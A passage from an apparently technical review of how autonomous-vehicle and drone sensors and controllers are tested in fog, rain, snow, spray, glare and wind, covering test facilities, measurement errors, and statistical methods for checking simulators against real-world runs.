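A transmissometer measures the visibility. It sends a beam over a known length L and records the share T of the light that arrives. Since T = e^(−βL) and V ≈ 3/β,

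V ≈ −3L / ln T

With a 10-metre beam, 55 per cent of the light reaches the receiver at a visibility of 50 metres. If the instrument reads one percentage point too high, the calculated visibility is wrong by less than 2 metres. At a visibility of 1,000 metres, 97 per cent of the light reaches the receiver, and the same error gives a calculated visibility of about 1,500 metres. A short beam therefore suits only thick fog. Cerema's instruments record visibility once a second and droplet sizes once a minute, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020).

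Fogs with the same visibility can differ in droplet size and water content. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes two fogs at Cerema, one with a mean droplet diameter of 2 micrometres, like the fog that forms over cooling ground at night, and one with 6 micrometres, like the fog that moist air forms over a cold surface. At equal visibility, water content is roughly proportional to droplet diameter, so the second fog holds about three times as much water. It weakens radar signals more and probably wets a lens sooner.

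Visibility in the fog also varies during a run. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, filmed 100 pedestrians at Cerema with the visibility set to 23 metres and then to 10. The measured averages were 21.8 and 9.1 metres, and at the 23-metre setting the visibility ranged from about 19 to 26 metres. They attribute this partly to hot, sunny weather outside. The detector's score stayed within 8 per cent of its value at 23 metres when the visibility was between 22 and 26 metres, and within 15 per cent when it was below 22.

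They call this effect limited, but their score averages over the pedestrians' whole route. A pedestrian at the back of the scene, 18 metres away, keeps about 6 per cent of the clear-air contrast at a visibility of 19 metres and about 12 per cent at 26 metres. A team should therefore match each image with the visibility measured when it was taken instead of the setting.

### The right rain rate from the wrong drops

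Rain plants spray water from nozzles in the ceiling or on masts. A narrower nozzle or a higher pressure produces more small drops, as *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* reports for a very large Japanese plant. The research group HM&Co found that the drops in a French climate chamber tended to be smaller than those in natural rain.

Small drops matter because the rain rate depends on the volume of the drops, while the loss of light depends on their cross-section. If all drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, a rain rate R gives

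β ≈ 3R / (D·v)

Rain falling at 10 millimetres per hour leaves a visibility of about 4.7 kilometres if its drops are 2 millimetres across and fall at 6.5 metres per second. If the drops are half a millimetre across and fall at about 2 metres per second, the same rate takes some 200 times as many drops and leaves a visibility of only about 360 metres. These calculated visibilities are somewhat too low, because raindrops scatter much of the light forwards, but they show how much visibility can differ at the same rainfall rate.

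Low ceilings cause another error. A drop released from rest reaches the speed

v(h) = v_t·√(1 − e^(−2gh/v_t²))

after falling a height h, where v_t is its final speed and g is gravity. After 2.2 metres, a 2-millimetre drop has reached 80 per cent of its final speed and a 4-millimetre drop 65 per cent. Slower drops stay in the air longer, so the same rate puts more of them in front of the sensor. Nozzles that spray downwards make up for some of the missing height. The Japanese plant's nozzles hang 16 metres up, high enough for practically any drop.

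Teams check the rain with a disdrometer, which counts drops as they cross a sheet of light and estimates their size and speed. In *Rain Validation*, the Swedish institute RISE considers its disdrometer's rainfall-rate reading unsuitable for artificial rain, so it calculates the water volume from the drop sizes instead.

Control-panel settings are even less reliable. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that the European project ROADVIEW made at Cerema and at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany.

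| Plant | Rate set (mm/h) | Rate measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| Cerema | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| Cerema | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| Cerema | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A component that passes at a setting of 50 on the CARISSMA plant has passed at about 31 millimetres per hour.

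### What the halls can hold

The engineering company AVL runs a test hall in Roding, Germany. *How to develop validated sensor models in adverse weather conditions?* (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, 2025) gives its area as 1,700 square metres, while AVL's *Mobility and Sensor Test Center* gives 1,600. According to an AVL press release, the part with rain and fog covers 1,000 square metres. AVL's team can run braking scenarios there with pedestrian dummies.

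*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes CARISSMA's indoor rain system, which is much narrower. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, the university that runs the centre, says it validated the system against measurements in natural conditions. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) reports the densest fog there. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidars, used a longer hall at the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI).

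| Facility | Area with weather | Rain (mm/h) | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVL, Roding | 1,000 m² | 5 to 98 | Yes |
| CARISSMA, indoor | 50 m × 4 m | 16 to 98 | Visibility down to 6 m |
| Cerema | 30 m × 5.5 m | Set as high as 175 in the tests above | Two droplet sizes |
| JARI | 200 m of track for fog, 100 m for rain | 30, 50 and 80 | Visibility of 10 to 80 m |
| Japan's large outdoor-scale plant | 44 m × 72 m | Up to about 300 | None listed |

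These plants are designed to produce heavy rain. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,428 millimetres of rain in 1,062 hours over two years at a site in Bedfordshire, an average of 1.3 millimetres per hour. The lightest rain at CARISSMA is twelve times as heavy as that average.

The length of the hall also limits the tests. A car at 50 km/h crosses 50 metres of rain in 3.6 seconds. A team can imitate longer distances by thickening the fog, because the loss of contrast depends only on distance divided by visibility. An object 20 metres away at a visibility of 30 metres keeps the same contrast as one 100 metres away at a visibility of 150 metres. But the nearer object appears five times as wide and tall in the image, so the scaled test is too easy.

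### Chamber rain compared with natural rain

Xia and colleagues compared the rain in a closed rain hall with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain they collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. They set the hall to its "drizzle" level and measured the drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The points lay on five parallel lines 60 centimetres apart, and the researchers estimated the rain on a sixth line from the neighbouring lines.

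For each line, they calculated a realism score, which approaches 1 as the mix of drop sizes and speeds gets closer to that of natural rain at a similar rate. They also aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and strength of the returned points with recordings made in real rain by the same model of lidar.

| Line | Average rain rate (mm/h) | Realism score | Lidar returns compared with natural rain |
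|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 15.8 | 0.23 | At or below the low end |
| III | 15.2 | 0.25 | At or below the low end |
| IV | 11.3 | 0.43 | Close |
| VI | 8.9 | 0.46 | Close |
| V | 6.4 | 0.69 | Too many points |

A single setting thus produced between 6.4 and 15.8 millimetres of rain per hour, depending on where the car drove. The hall also made too many small, slow drops, and the mix of drops was least natural on the wettest lines. Xia and colleagues recommend lines IV and VI, although both score below 0.5.

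Line V had the most natural drops but still gave an unnatural lidar result. The rain may not be the cause, because the number of lidar points also depends on the dummy's exact position and surface. Smith and colleagues saw the number of points on a target rise during natural rain, probably because its surface was wet.

Xia and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.31 millimetres per hour for line IV, but their nine measured points vary much more along the line, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. They probably get the smaller figure because they interpolate many extra points and count each as a measurement.

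*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* argues that repeatability matters more than the difference between artificial and natural weather. This is reasonable for comparing two detectors in the same hall, provided the artificial drops affect both equally. It doesn't hold for stating a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour for road use, which also requires measurements of the drops.

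### Rain on a moving car

A rain test on a parked car puts too little water on its forward-facing sensors. Each cubic metre of air holds a volume R/v of rainwater, where R is the rainfall rate and v is the speed of the falling drops, so an upright lens cover on a car driving at speed u receives water at the rate R·u/v. In rain of 10 millimetres per hour, that is about 38 millimetres per hour at 90 km/h, and almost zero on a parked car without wind. The true figure for the moving car is lower than 38 because the air flowing around it carries some small drops past the lens.

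*Drive-Thru Climate Tunnel* (Pao, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes an enclosed section with controlled rain that a vehicle drives through. The group, at Ontario Tech University in Canada, has built a scale model with a small vehicle that carries cameras and lidar. They can change the tunnel's length, the vehicle's speed and the rain rate. At full size, a car at 90 km/h would need 1.5 kilometres of tunnel for every minute of rain, so such a tunnel would be impractical for studying how water builds up on a lens over several minutes.

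A wind tunnel can show this, because the car stands still while a fan blows the drops against it for as long as the team likes. The scene in front of the camera also stands still. In *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022), the robotaxi company Zoox says it combines wind tunnels and weather chambers with simulations of the airflow around the vehicle.

### Snow, ice, spray and low sun

Snow guns blow fine water droplets into cold air, where they freeze into small, dense grains. Natural flakes are flat or branched, fall slowly and clump together. Artificial snow is therefore better for testing braking or blocked sensor covers than for testing how far a camera or lidar can detect objects through snowfall.

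To test on ice, a team can flood a track in freezing weather and measure its friction by braking a car. The friction coefficient is v²/2gd, where v is the speed when braking starts, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the stopping distance. The coefficient is 0.10 if a car stops from 30 km/h in 35 metres. Ice becomes more slippery as it nears its melting point, so the track can change within an hour of sunrise. The team should repeat the braking test through the day and record the ice temperature.

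Testing sensors in road spray requires another vehicle to throw up the water. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes earlier tests in which cars drove over a wetted road while sensors recorded the plume, some from the roadside and some from a car behind. The spray degraded lidar more than radar. The amount of spray depends on the water depth, the tyres and the speed, so the test team has to log all three, along with the gap between the vehicles.

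Low sun is difficult to produce indoors. A strong lamp can blind a parked camera, but unlike sunlight, its light changes in strength and angle as the car moves. If the lamp is 40 metres ahead of the camera and 5 metres above it, then after the car drives 20 metres towards it, the light is four times as strong and its angle has doubled from 7 to 14 degrees. An outdoor track facing the sunset is better, but at 50 degrees north near the equinox, the sun takes only about 25 minutes to sink from 6 to 2 degrees above the horizon.

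### Gusts for drones

For a drone, wind is often the condition that matters most, and the learned component may be the flight controller. Some wind tunnels for drones use a wall of small fans instead of one large fan. The wall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has more than 1,200 fans, each individually controlled by computer, so the wind can vary over time and across the wall.

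A common test gust starts from a steady wind U, adds up to A metres per second and returns to U after T seconds:

w(t) = U + (A/2)·(1 − cos(2πt/T))

With U = 8, A = 4 and T = 2, the wind peaks at 12 metres per second after one second. The gust reaches the drone smoothed and delayed, because the fans take time to change speed and the air needs a quarter of a second to travel 2 metres at 8 metres per second. The team should therefore first measure the wind where the drone will fly, without the drone there.

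During the flight, motion-capture cameras usually record how far the drone strays from its planned path, and the drone logs its motor commands, which show how much power it has in reserve. A drone that holds its position with the motors at 95 per cent of full power has passed, but a slightly stronger gust would push it away.

In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues tested Neural-Fly, a learned drone controller, at the Caltech wall. They trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data in winds up to about 6 metres per second. The network learned what different winds have in common, and the controller adjusted a few coefficients during flight to suit the current wind. The drone flew figures of eight in winds up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the strongest wind in its training, and in a wind that rose and fell like a sine wave. Its position error was roughly two and a half to four times smaller than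 a conventional controller's.

The result is good evidence that the controller copes with stronger wind from the same fans. A smooth sine wave is much easier to follow than the gust at the corner of a building, which can strike one rotor before the others. The researchers also flew the drone outdoors, but they could not control the wind there.

### Proving grounds and virtual traffic

On a proving ground, the team can let the car fail, because soft dummies and foam cars on low, remote-controlled platforms take the impact. Robots can drive the other vehicles along the same path each time. Timing has to be precise, so the platform should start when the car reaches a given point, not when a person presses a button. The team also repeats each case and reports the spread of results, because one avoided collision may be luck.

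The American Automobile Association (AAA) mounted a water jet on the roof of production cars to spray the windscreen in front of the camera. According to Grant, the cars struck a stationary target in 33 per cent of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping was ineffective in 69 per cent of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned that its performance had dropped. The jet tests the camera, the wipers and the warning together, but it leaves the air further ahead clear, so heavy rain could reduce performance more.

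Standard dummies also make the test easier than the street. Segonne and Duthon note that a draft standard for emergency braking tests uses one certified dummy with a fixed size and clothing. In their chamber, the detector scored 35 per cent lower in clear air and 39 per cent lower in fog on pedestrians carrying something large, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella, than on pedestrians carrying nothing. They needed about 15 different pedestrians to keep the score from varying by 10 per cent or more between random selections. A track team could at least change the dummy's clothes and give it an umbrella.

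Simulated traffic prevents physical collisions with other vehicles. Mcity, a 13-hectare mock city at the University of Michigan, has a roundabout, a railway crossing and movable building fronts. Feng and colleagues, whose work on dense reinforcement learning is described in an earlier section, tested a real automated car there and on a highway track. They surrounded the car with simulated vehicles, and the search program set how dangerously those vehicles cut in.

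On a wet track, such a test would combine real grip with dangerous virtual traffic. But if the simulator sends the virtual vehicles' positions directly to the car's software, fog or spray can't hide them. The team then has to add realistic detection errors or inject the vehicles into the sensor data as the previous section describes.

### Waiting for the weather on real roads

Teams that test in natural weather can wait a long time for the conditions they need. From January 2022 to March 2024, Smith and colleagues kept radars, lidars and cameras pointed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. Visibility fell below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, about 1 per cent of the time, and only a few fogs occurred when the light was usable and the sensors were working.

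The wait revealed effects that a short chamber run can miss. During one fog, the radar signal weakened for hours while visibility stayed low but steady, probably because water collected on the targets and the sensor. After rain, the sensors took time to recover. In rain below 7 millimetres per hour, drops on the camera's window sometimes blurred the image more than an earlier downpour had. By comparison, each measurement made at CARISSMA for *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* lasted five seconds.

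Road-test teams use climate records to find places where the missing condition is common, then keep a vehicle and crew ready for when it is forecast. Recording the weather is harder on the road than at a fixed site. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), from a British sensor project, calls measuring the weather one of the programme's biggest challenges. Even with five disdrometers around one field, Smith and colleagues had an uncertainty of up to about 20 millimetres per hour in the heaviest rain. Their values are one-minute averages, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in a minute. Instruments on the car are therefore better than the nearest weather station, though the car's airflow disturbs them.

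Waymo said in October 2025 that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also said that it tests its cars on ice on closed courses, continues testing in simulation after the snow has melted, and keeps the sensors clear with heating and automatic cleaning. It did not break down the miles by snowfall, temperature or road surface, or give a failure rate.

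Hunt (2026) reported in PhillyVoice that Waymo released footage in March from six snowy locations, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. The company said it was adjusting how it charges the cars in freezing weather, studying how each city clears its roads, and refining where it drops passengers off when snowbanks line the kerb. In April, it tested its newest system in Truckee, California, with a safety driver. The town said nobody had formally told it about the test, according to KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026). These reports show where the cars drove and what the company wants to improve, but not how well the cars drove.

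### Planning a day in the chamber

Suppose a team has one day to compare two pedestrian detectors in fog and rain. In the JARI hall, the fog took about 10 minutes to return to full density, and the LIBRE team warmed up each lidar for at least 30 minutes. A plan could look like this, with five runs of about three minutes at each level:

| Time | Condition |
|---|---|
| 8.00 | Sensors warm up; calibration |
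| 8.45 | Clear air, dry hall |
| 9.15 | Fog at 100, 50 and 25 metres |
| 10.45 | Ventilation, then clear air |
| 11.15 | Fog at 25, 50 and 100 metres |
| 12.45 | Ventilation, drying and lunch |
| 13.30 | Clear air |
| 14.00 | Rain at 5, 20 and 50 millimetres per hour |
| 15.15 | Rain at 50, 20 and 5 millimetres per hour |
| 16.30 | Clear air, lens still wet |
| 17.00 | Clear air, lens wiped |

Rain comes last because it wets the floor, the dummy and the lens. The three fog levels run in one order and then in reverse, so each has the same average time of day, and any steady warming of the hall or sensor drift affects all three about equally. A run that thins the fog continuously is quicker, but each visibility level lasts only a moment. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) describes such a run at Cerema, from 10 to 100 metres of visibility.

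The clear-air runs show whether anything other than the weather has changed. If a detector finds the dummy in 98 per cent of images at 8.45 and in 90 per cent at 17.00, with the lens wiped, some of the loss in the fog and rain runs may have the same cause. The team then has to look for that cause, which might be condensation behind the lens cover, before it compares the fog and rain levels.

A reference sensor helps to trace such changes. This can be a second camera with fixed exposure that films a black-and-white target all day, alongside the transmissometer and the disdrometer. If the target's contrast at a measured visibility of 50 metres is the same in both fog sessions but a detector's score differs, the fog probably did not cause the difference.

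The team can label fewer images, since Segonne and Duthon found that one image per second gave practically the same score as 19. Adding a different pedestrian is much more useful than adding images from the same walk. Ten runs at each level are enough to find a large difference between the detectors, but far too few to show that either detector fails less than once in a hundred encounters.

### What no facility reproduces well

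Fog on a motorway extends for hundreds of metres and comes in banks. Most fog halls are shorter than a motorway stopping distance, and their operators try to keep the fog even, so driving into a sudden fog bank at 90 km/h still has to be tested on the road or in simulation. So does spray from several lorries at motorway speed, because a single lead vehicle on a wetted strip produces one plume, without the wind and passing traffic that mix it.

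It is also hard to reproduce wet snow that sticks to a sensor for an hour while the heater melts part of it. The result depends on temperature, speed, airflow and the salt on the road, and a chamber usually controls only some of these. Flooding a track is a poor imitation of freezing rain because the whole surface freezes, whereas freezing rain leaves clear ice in patches, often on bridges first.

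For a few minutes after a shower, low sun on a wet road can cause glare from both the sky and the asphalt. A team can reproduce the grip and reflection closely by wetting a test track before sunset and driving towards the sun. The test still lacks broken clouds, drying patches and oncoming cars with their headlamps on, and repeating it requires another clear evening.

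## Checking that test results carry over to real operation

Test chambers and road tests cover only part of the range of severe weather, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation, and a team has to check how far it can trust that evidence. The team can compare the simulator with reality at three levels: the sensor signal, the component's response to that signal, and whether the whole system succeeds or fails in the same scenarios.

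Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to narrow the simulation-to-real gap. Only 61 reported measures from more than one of four families: sensor signals and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. The other studies can't show whether a more accurate signal makes the simulated test verdict more accurate.

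### Signal, response and outcome

The earlier example of a simulator that keeps dry friction in the rain shows how the first two levels can match while the third does not. The simulated images can look exactly like the real street, and the detector can find the pedestrian at the same distance in both, yet the simulated car stops in time and the real car hits the pedestrian.

A nearly perfect simulated signal can also produce a different response from the detector. If the detector reports only objects with a confidence above 0.5, and it gives a real pedestrian 0.52 and the simulated copy 0.48, it will miss the pedestrian in simulation because of a difference that no person could see.

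Simulated and real tests can also have the same outcome when their signals differ. Suppose the simulated pedestrian looks like a plastic doll, and the detector finds it at 45 metres but finds a real person at 60. The car needs 27 metres to react and stop on a wet road, so it stops in time in both cases. The outcomes agree only because both detection distances exceed 27 metres. If fog halves them to 22.5 and 30 metres, the real car still stops in time but the simulated car does not.

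Two errors in a simulator may cancel out. If its images are too clear and its brakes too weak, it could match the track results for one car, then give wrong results for the next model with better brakes. A team that compares only outcomes would not discover the errors until the brakes changed.

### Running the same scenarios twice

In paired testing, a team runs each scenario both on a track and in simulation. It should run the real test first and log what happened, including the measured visibility, the road friction and the moment the dummy began to move. It then builds the simulated scenario from the log instead of the plan. Otherwise, if the dummy started half a second late on the track but on time in the simulator, the team would count that delay as a simulator error.

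Comparing signals, detector responses and outcomes requires separate runs. In closed loop, the real and simulated cars soon reach slightly different positions, which alone makes their sensor signals differ. To compare signals, the team should place the simulated sensor at the positions the real sensor passed through. It can run the detector on both sets of signals to compare responses, and let the simulated car drive freely to compare outcomes.

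The vehicle model needs its own check, with the same commands sent to the real and the simulated car. When Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this with their model car, the simulated car's turning radius was 45 per cent too small on left turns but only 14 per cent too small on right turns. They suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns. Checking only right turns would have missed the larger error.

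| Level | Possible measure | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Mean distance from each real lidar point to the nearest simulated one | A missing pedestrian |
| Response | Difference in detection rate at equal distances | Misses that occur in different images |
| Outcome | Share of scenarios with the same pass or fail | Real failures that the simulator never reproduces |
| Ranking of versions or conditions | Spearman's rank correlation | An error that shifts every score equally |

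The lidar measure is an average over the whole scan, so it can hide an important error. Suppose a real scan has 60,000 points, of which 30 fall on a pedestrian, and the simulator leaves the pedestrian out. Even if each of those 30 points is 5 metres from the nearest simulated point, the mean distance rises by only 2.5 millimetres. The team should therefore calculate signal distances separately for the objects that the car has to react to.

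As with synthetic weather, a high rank correlation can help a team choose between two detectors, but it can't justify a pass mark. In the July 2026 street tests, even the rankings agreed only moderately.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A simulator can pass a system that fails in reality (a missed failure) or fail one that succeeds in reality (a false alarm). Missed failures give engineers false confidence, and false alarms send them looking for defects that don't exist.

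The model-car study has enough results for a small table. Two driving systems each drove three layouts, with three to eight runs per combination, in simulation and with the real car. In every combination, either all the simulated runs or all the real runs had the same result, so pairing the simulated and real runs differently would not change the table.

| | Failed in reality | Passed in reality |
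|---|---|---|
| **Failed in simulation** | 0 | 5 (false alarms) |
| **Passed in simulation** | 7 (missed failures) | 17 |

Simulation and reality agreed in 17 of 29 runs, or 59 per cent, but the simulator reproduced none of the seven real failures, and all five failures it produced were false. Predicting a pass for every run would have agreed with reality in 22 runs. The team should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulator missed and the share of simulated failures that were false, as well as the overall agreement.

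The 29 runs repeat only six different cases, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to another car. Repeated runs do help with another problem, which is that the same scenario can turn out differently each time. If a system fails half the time in some scenario, two real runs will give the same result only half the time, and no simulator can be expected to match a real run more often than that. The team should first measure how often real runs agree, and then judge the simulator against that figure.

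In a table comparing simulated and real results, real failures are the hardest entries to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a simulator misses fewer than one real failure in ten, a team needs it to reproduce about 30 in a row. The team should therefore choose track scenarios close to the system's limits, where real failures are likely.

### Checking sensor models against chamber data

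The *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (2024) distinguishes sensor models that generate raw images or point clouds from those that skip the signal and produce a list of detected objects. A team can check an object-list model only at the response stage and later, while a raw-signal model can also be checked at earlier stages. VIVID (2024), a white paper from a German-Japanese project on virtual validation, describes a sequence that starts with laboratory checks of a model's parts, then compares the complete model with a sensor installed on a real vehicle, and ends with the consistency of the results and the safety argument.

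AVL has built a digital copy of its weather hall in Roding. According to its talk at the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, the team can repeat the hall's braking and pedestrian scenarios one by one in the copy, with the same rain, fog and light. AVL says this can achieve "good alignment" between the sensor model and the real measurements, but the abstract gives no figures. At CARISSMA, the THI researchers planned to measure natural weather, set their rain and fog plants to match it, build models from the sensor measurements taken there, and then validate the models.

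A digital copy that agrees with a test hall has been tested only against that hall's weather. If the hall's rain has too many small, slow drops, a sensor model tuned to it will probably overestimate how much natural rain weakens a lidar signal at the same rainfall rate. Findings from the hall therefore also need to be compared with road data, as AVL does.

Chamber data can correct a model as well as test it. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* started with a physical model of radar and lidar in rain and fog that left out secondary effects, such as droplets on the sensor and changes in how strongly a pedestrian reflects when wet. Adjusting the model with measurements improved its predictions. A team that does this needs to test the model on measurements that were not used to adjust it. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) is one of several datasets made for comparing sensor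 models. It includes targets 10 to 112 metres away and records of drop sizes, wind and visibility.

The British project Sim4CAMSens, led by the simulation company Claytex, collected winter data in Scotland. TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (2025) explains that the team kept sensors and targets still so that only the weather changed. The team defined the reference signal as the echo or image of a target with no precipitation and visibility above 2 kilometres, and measured it before and after each spell of bad weather. The simulated sensor has to reproduce the difference between this reference and the signal in snow.

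Dempsey reports in *Frost bytes* that the team tested four cameras, five lidars, five radars and a thermal camera. It mounted four of the lidars and the thermal camera underneath the main housing, sheltered from rain and snow, so that any loss of signal came from the air and not from droplets on the sensor. Data from these five sensors are therefore good for checking a model of falling snow, but can't show whether a model handles a snow-covered lens.

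TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* describes a method for deriving how accurate a simulator has to be from engineering requirements. For example, if a car needs 27 metres to stop and its detector finds pedestrians at 30 metres in the simulator, an error of more than 3 metres in the simulated detection distance could mean that the real car would not stop in time.

Cenex Expo's *Sim4CAMSens project launches Final Report* claims that the tests identified and quantified "all the noise factors" that affect the sensors, which is a bold claim for any weather campaign. Each model's error on measurements not used to build it would be more useful to a test team.

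### Do more realistic images make better tests?

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, produced results that bear on whether more realistic images make a test more predictive. They trained three lane-keeping networks in two versions each. One version used plain simulator images, and the other used images that a generative network had translated to look like photographs of a real track, in both training and testing.

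One study combined two general-purpose simulators to predict the behaviour of a simulated copy of a small physical car. With the translated images, the steering errors in the two simulators came closer to those in the copy for two of the three networks, but the correlation between predicted and actual failures fell for all three, from 0.71 to 0.46, from 0.70 to 0.42 and from 0.57 to 0.45.

The two versions of each network had learned from different images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. The versions with realistic images also drove better, completing 95 per cent of trial roads against 69 per cent for the others, and failures are harder to predict when there are fewer of them. Still, a team that looked only at the steering errors would have concluded that the realistic images improved the test.

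### Testing on two simulators

Biagiola and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether two imperfect simulators could stand in for a better one. They chose Udacity and BeamNG, which use different physics engines. A search program generated difficult roads in each simulator, and the team then ran every road in the other one too. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of curves, calculated the failure rates p₁ and p₂ of each group in the two simulators, and multiplied them:

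p = p₁ · p₂

If the car always fails on a group of roads in Udacity but never in BeamNG, the product of the two failure rates is zero and the group counts as safe. This removed a false alarm for roads with three moderately sharp turns, because the car also stayed on those roads in the target simulator.

| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
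| Dave-2, realistic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The table gives the correlation between each failure rate and the failure rate in the target simulator. The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, though in two of them by 0.01 or less. With Epoch and realistic images, it did worse than either simulator alone. Its main advantage is that it usually keeps a team from choosing the worse simulator, since a team rarely knows in advance which is better.

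The product of the two simulators' failure rates is a score for ranking roads and shouldn't be read as a failure rate. If both simulators were perfect and the true failure rate were 50 per cent, the product would be 25 per cent. Keeping only the failures on which the simulators agree reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If only one simulator models water on the lens, this rule discards every failure that the water causes. If neither models it, both will give the same wrong result. For a safety test, a team might do better to investigate every failure from either simulator, and use agreement to decide which to try first on the track.

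Biagiola and colleagues did not test a real car. They justified the target simulator with earlier work, which found that steering angles in that simulator were statistically indistinguishable from those of the real car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco later found that a version of the same simulator had the wrong turning circles, so similar steering commands don't guarantee similar paths.

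### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Instead of asking whether a simulator is good enough to replace real tests, a team can use a few paired runs to measure its error and then correct a large number of simulated runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied a standard statistical method, control variates, to this problem. Let F be the result of a real run, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and G the simulated result for the same scenario. The team has n paired runs and k further runs that exist only in simulation, with results G′. The combined estimate of the real average is

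μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where β is the weight given to the simulator.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials and in 46 of the same 50 trials in simulation. In 1,000 further simulated trials, it succeeds 900 times. With β = 1, the estimated real success rate is 0.80 − 0.92 + 0.90 = 0.78. The simulator overstated the success rate by 12 percentage points in the 50 paired trials, so the team subtracts 12 points from the 90 per cent.

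The estimate stays right on average however wrong the simulator is. If the paired and the simulated-only scenarios come from the same distribution, G and G′ have the same expected value, so

E[μ̂] = E[F] − βE[G] + βE[G′] = E[F]

The simulator's average appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels out. The quality of the simulator affects only the precision of the estimate. With the best choice of β, its variance is

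Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1, the best β is zero, and the team is left with the variance of its n real runs. With ρ = 0.5 and an unlimited number of simulated runs, the variance falls by a quarter, and with ρ = 0.9 by 81 per cent. More simulated runs can't push it below (1 − ρ²)/n times the variance of F, so beyond some point only a better simulator or more real runs will help.

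Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving logs and simulations reconstructed from them. For the nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation ρ was 0.995, and 138 paired runs combined with 781 simulated runs gave the same precision as 807 real runs. The high correlation is probably due in large part to the set-up, since a simulator that rebuilds a recorded scene also reproduces the distances in it. Matching real results would be harder for a simulator that had to generate the scene or add rain to it.

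The easier test can be something other than a simulator of reality. Luo and colleagues also used open-loop scores to make estimates of closed-loop results more precise. For scenes near long vehicles, 350 paired runs gave an estimate of path error as precise as one from 715 closed-loop runs alone.

In their third test, a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation ρ was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by just 0.3 per cent. They then used 50 of their 200 paired runs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the command and the simulated error, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report a benefit equivalent to 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 runs used for training. By the variances they report, the 200 pairs gave about the same precision as 212 real tests alone.

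Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a similar method for robot arms that gives the simulator full weight (β = 1). They draw the test scenes at random, rebuild each in simulation, and choose at random which to run on the real robot. Their confidence intervals hold for any number of trials and require only that scores lie between 0 and 1. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent.

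Giving simulated results full weight (β = 1) is risky when the simulator is poor. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ)·Var(F)/n. This is lower than the variance from the real trials alone only if the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5, and at ρ = 0 it is twice as high. Badithela and colleagues include a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help, and they offer a hedged version of the method that also uses an interval from the real trials alone.

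Neither method solves the problem of rare failures. Both estimate an average, and 138 real runs without a collision give no information about whether simulated collisions correspond to real ones. Luo and colleagues also point out that teams tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenarios, which breaks the assumption that the paired and simulated runs share a distribution. If the paired runs are all dry and half of the simulated ones are wet, the simulator's averages over the two sets no longer cancel, and the estimate is biased by β times their difference.

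### From mild weather to severe weather

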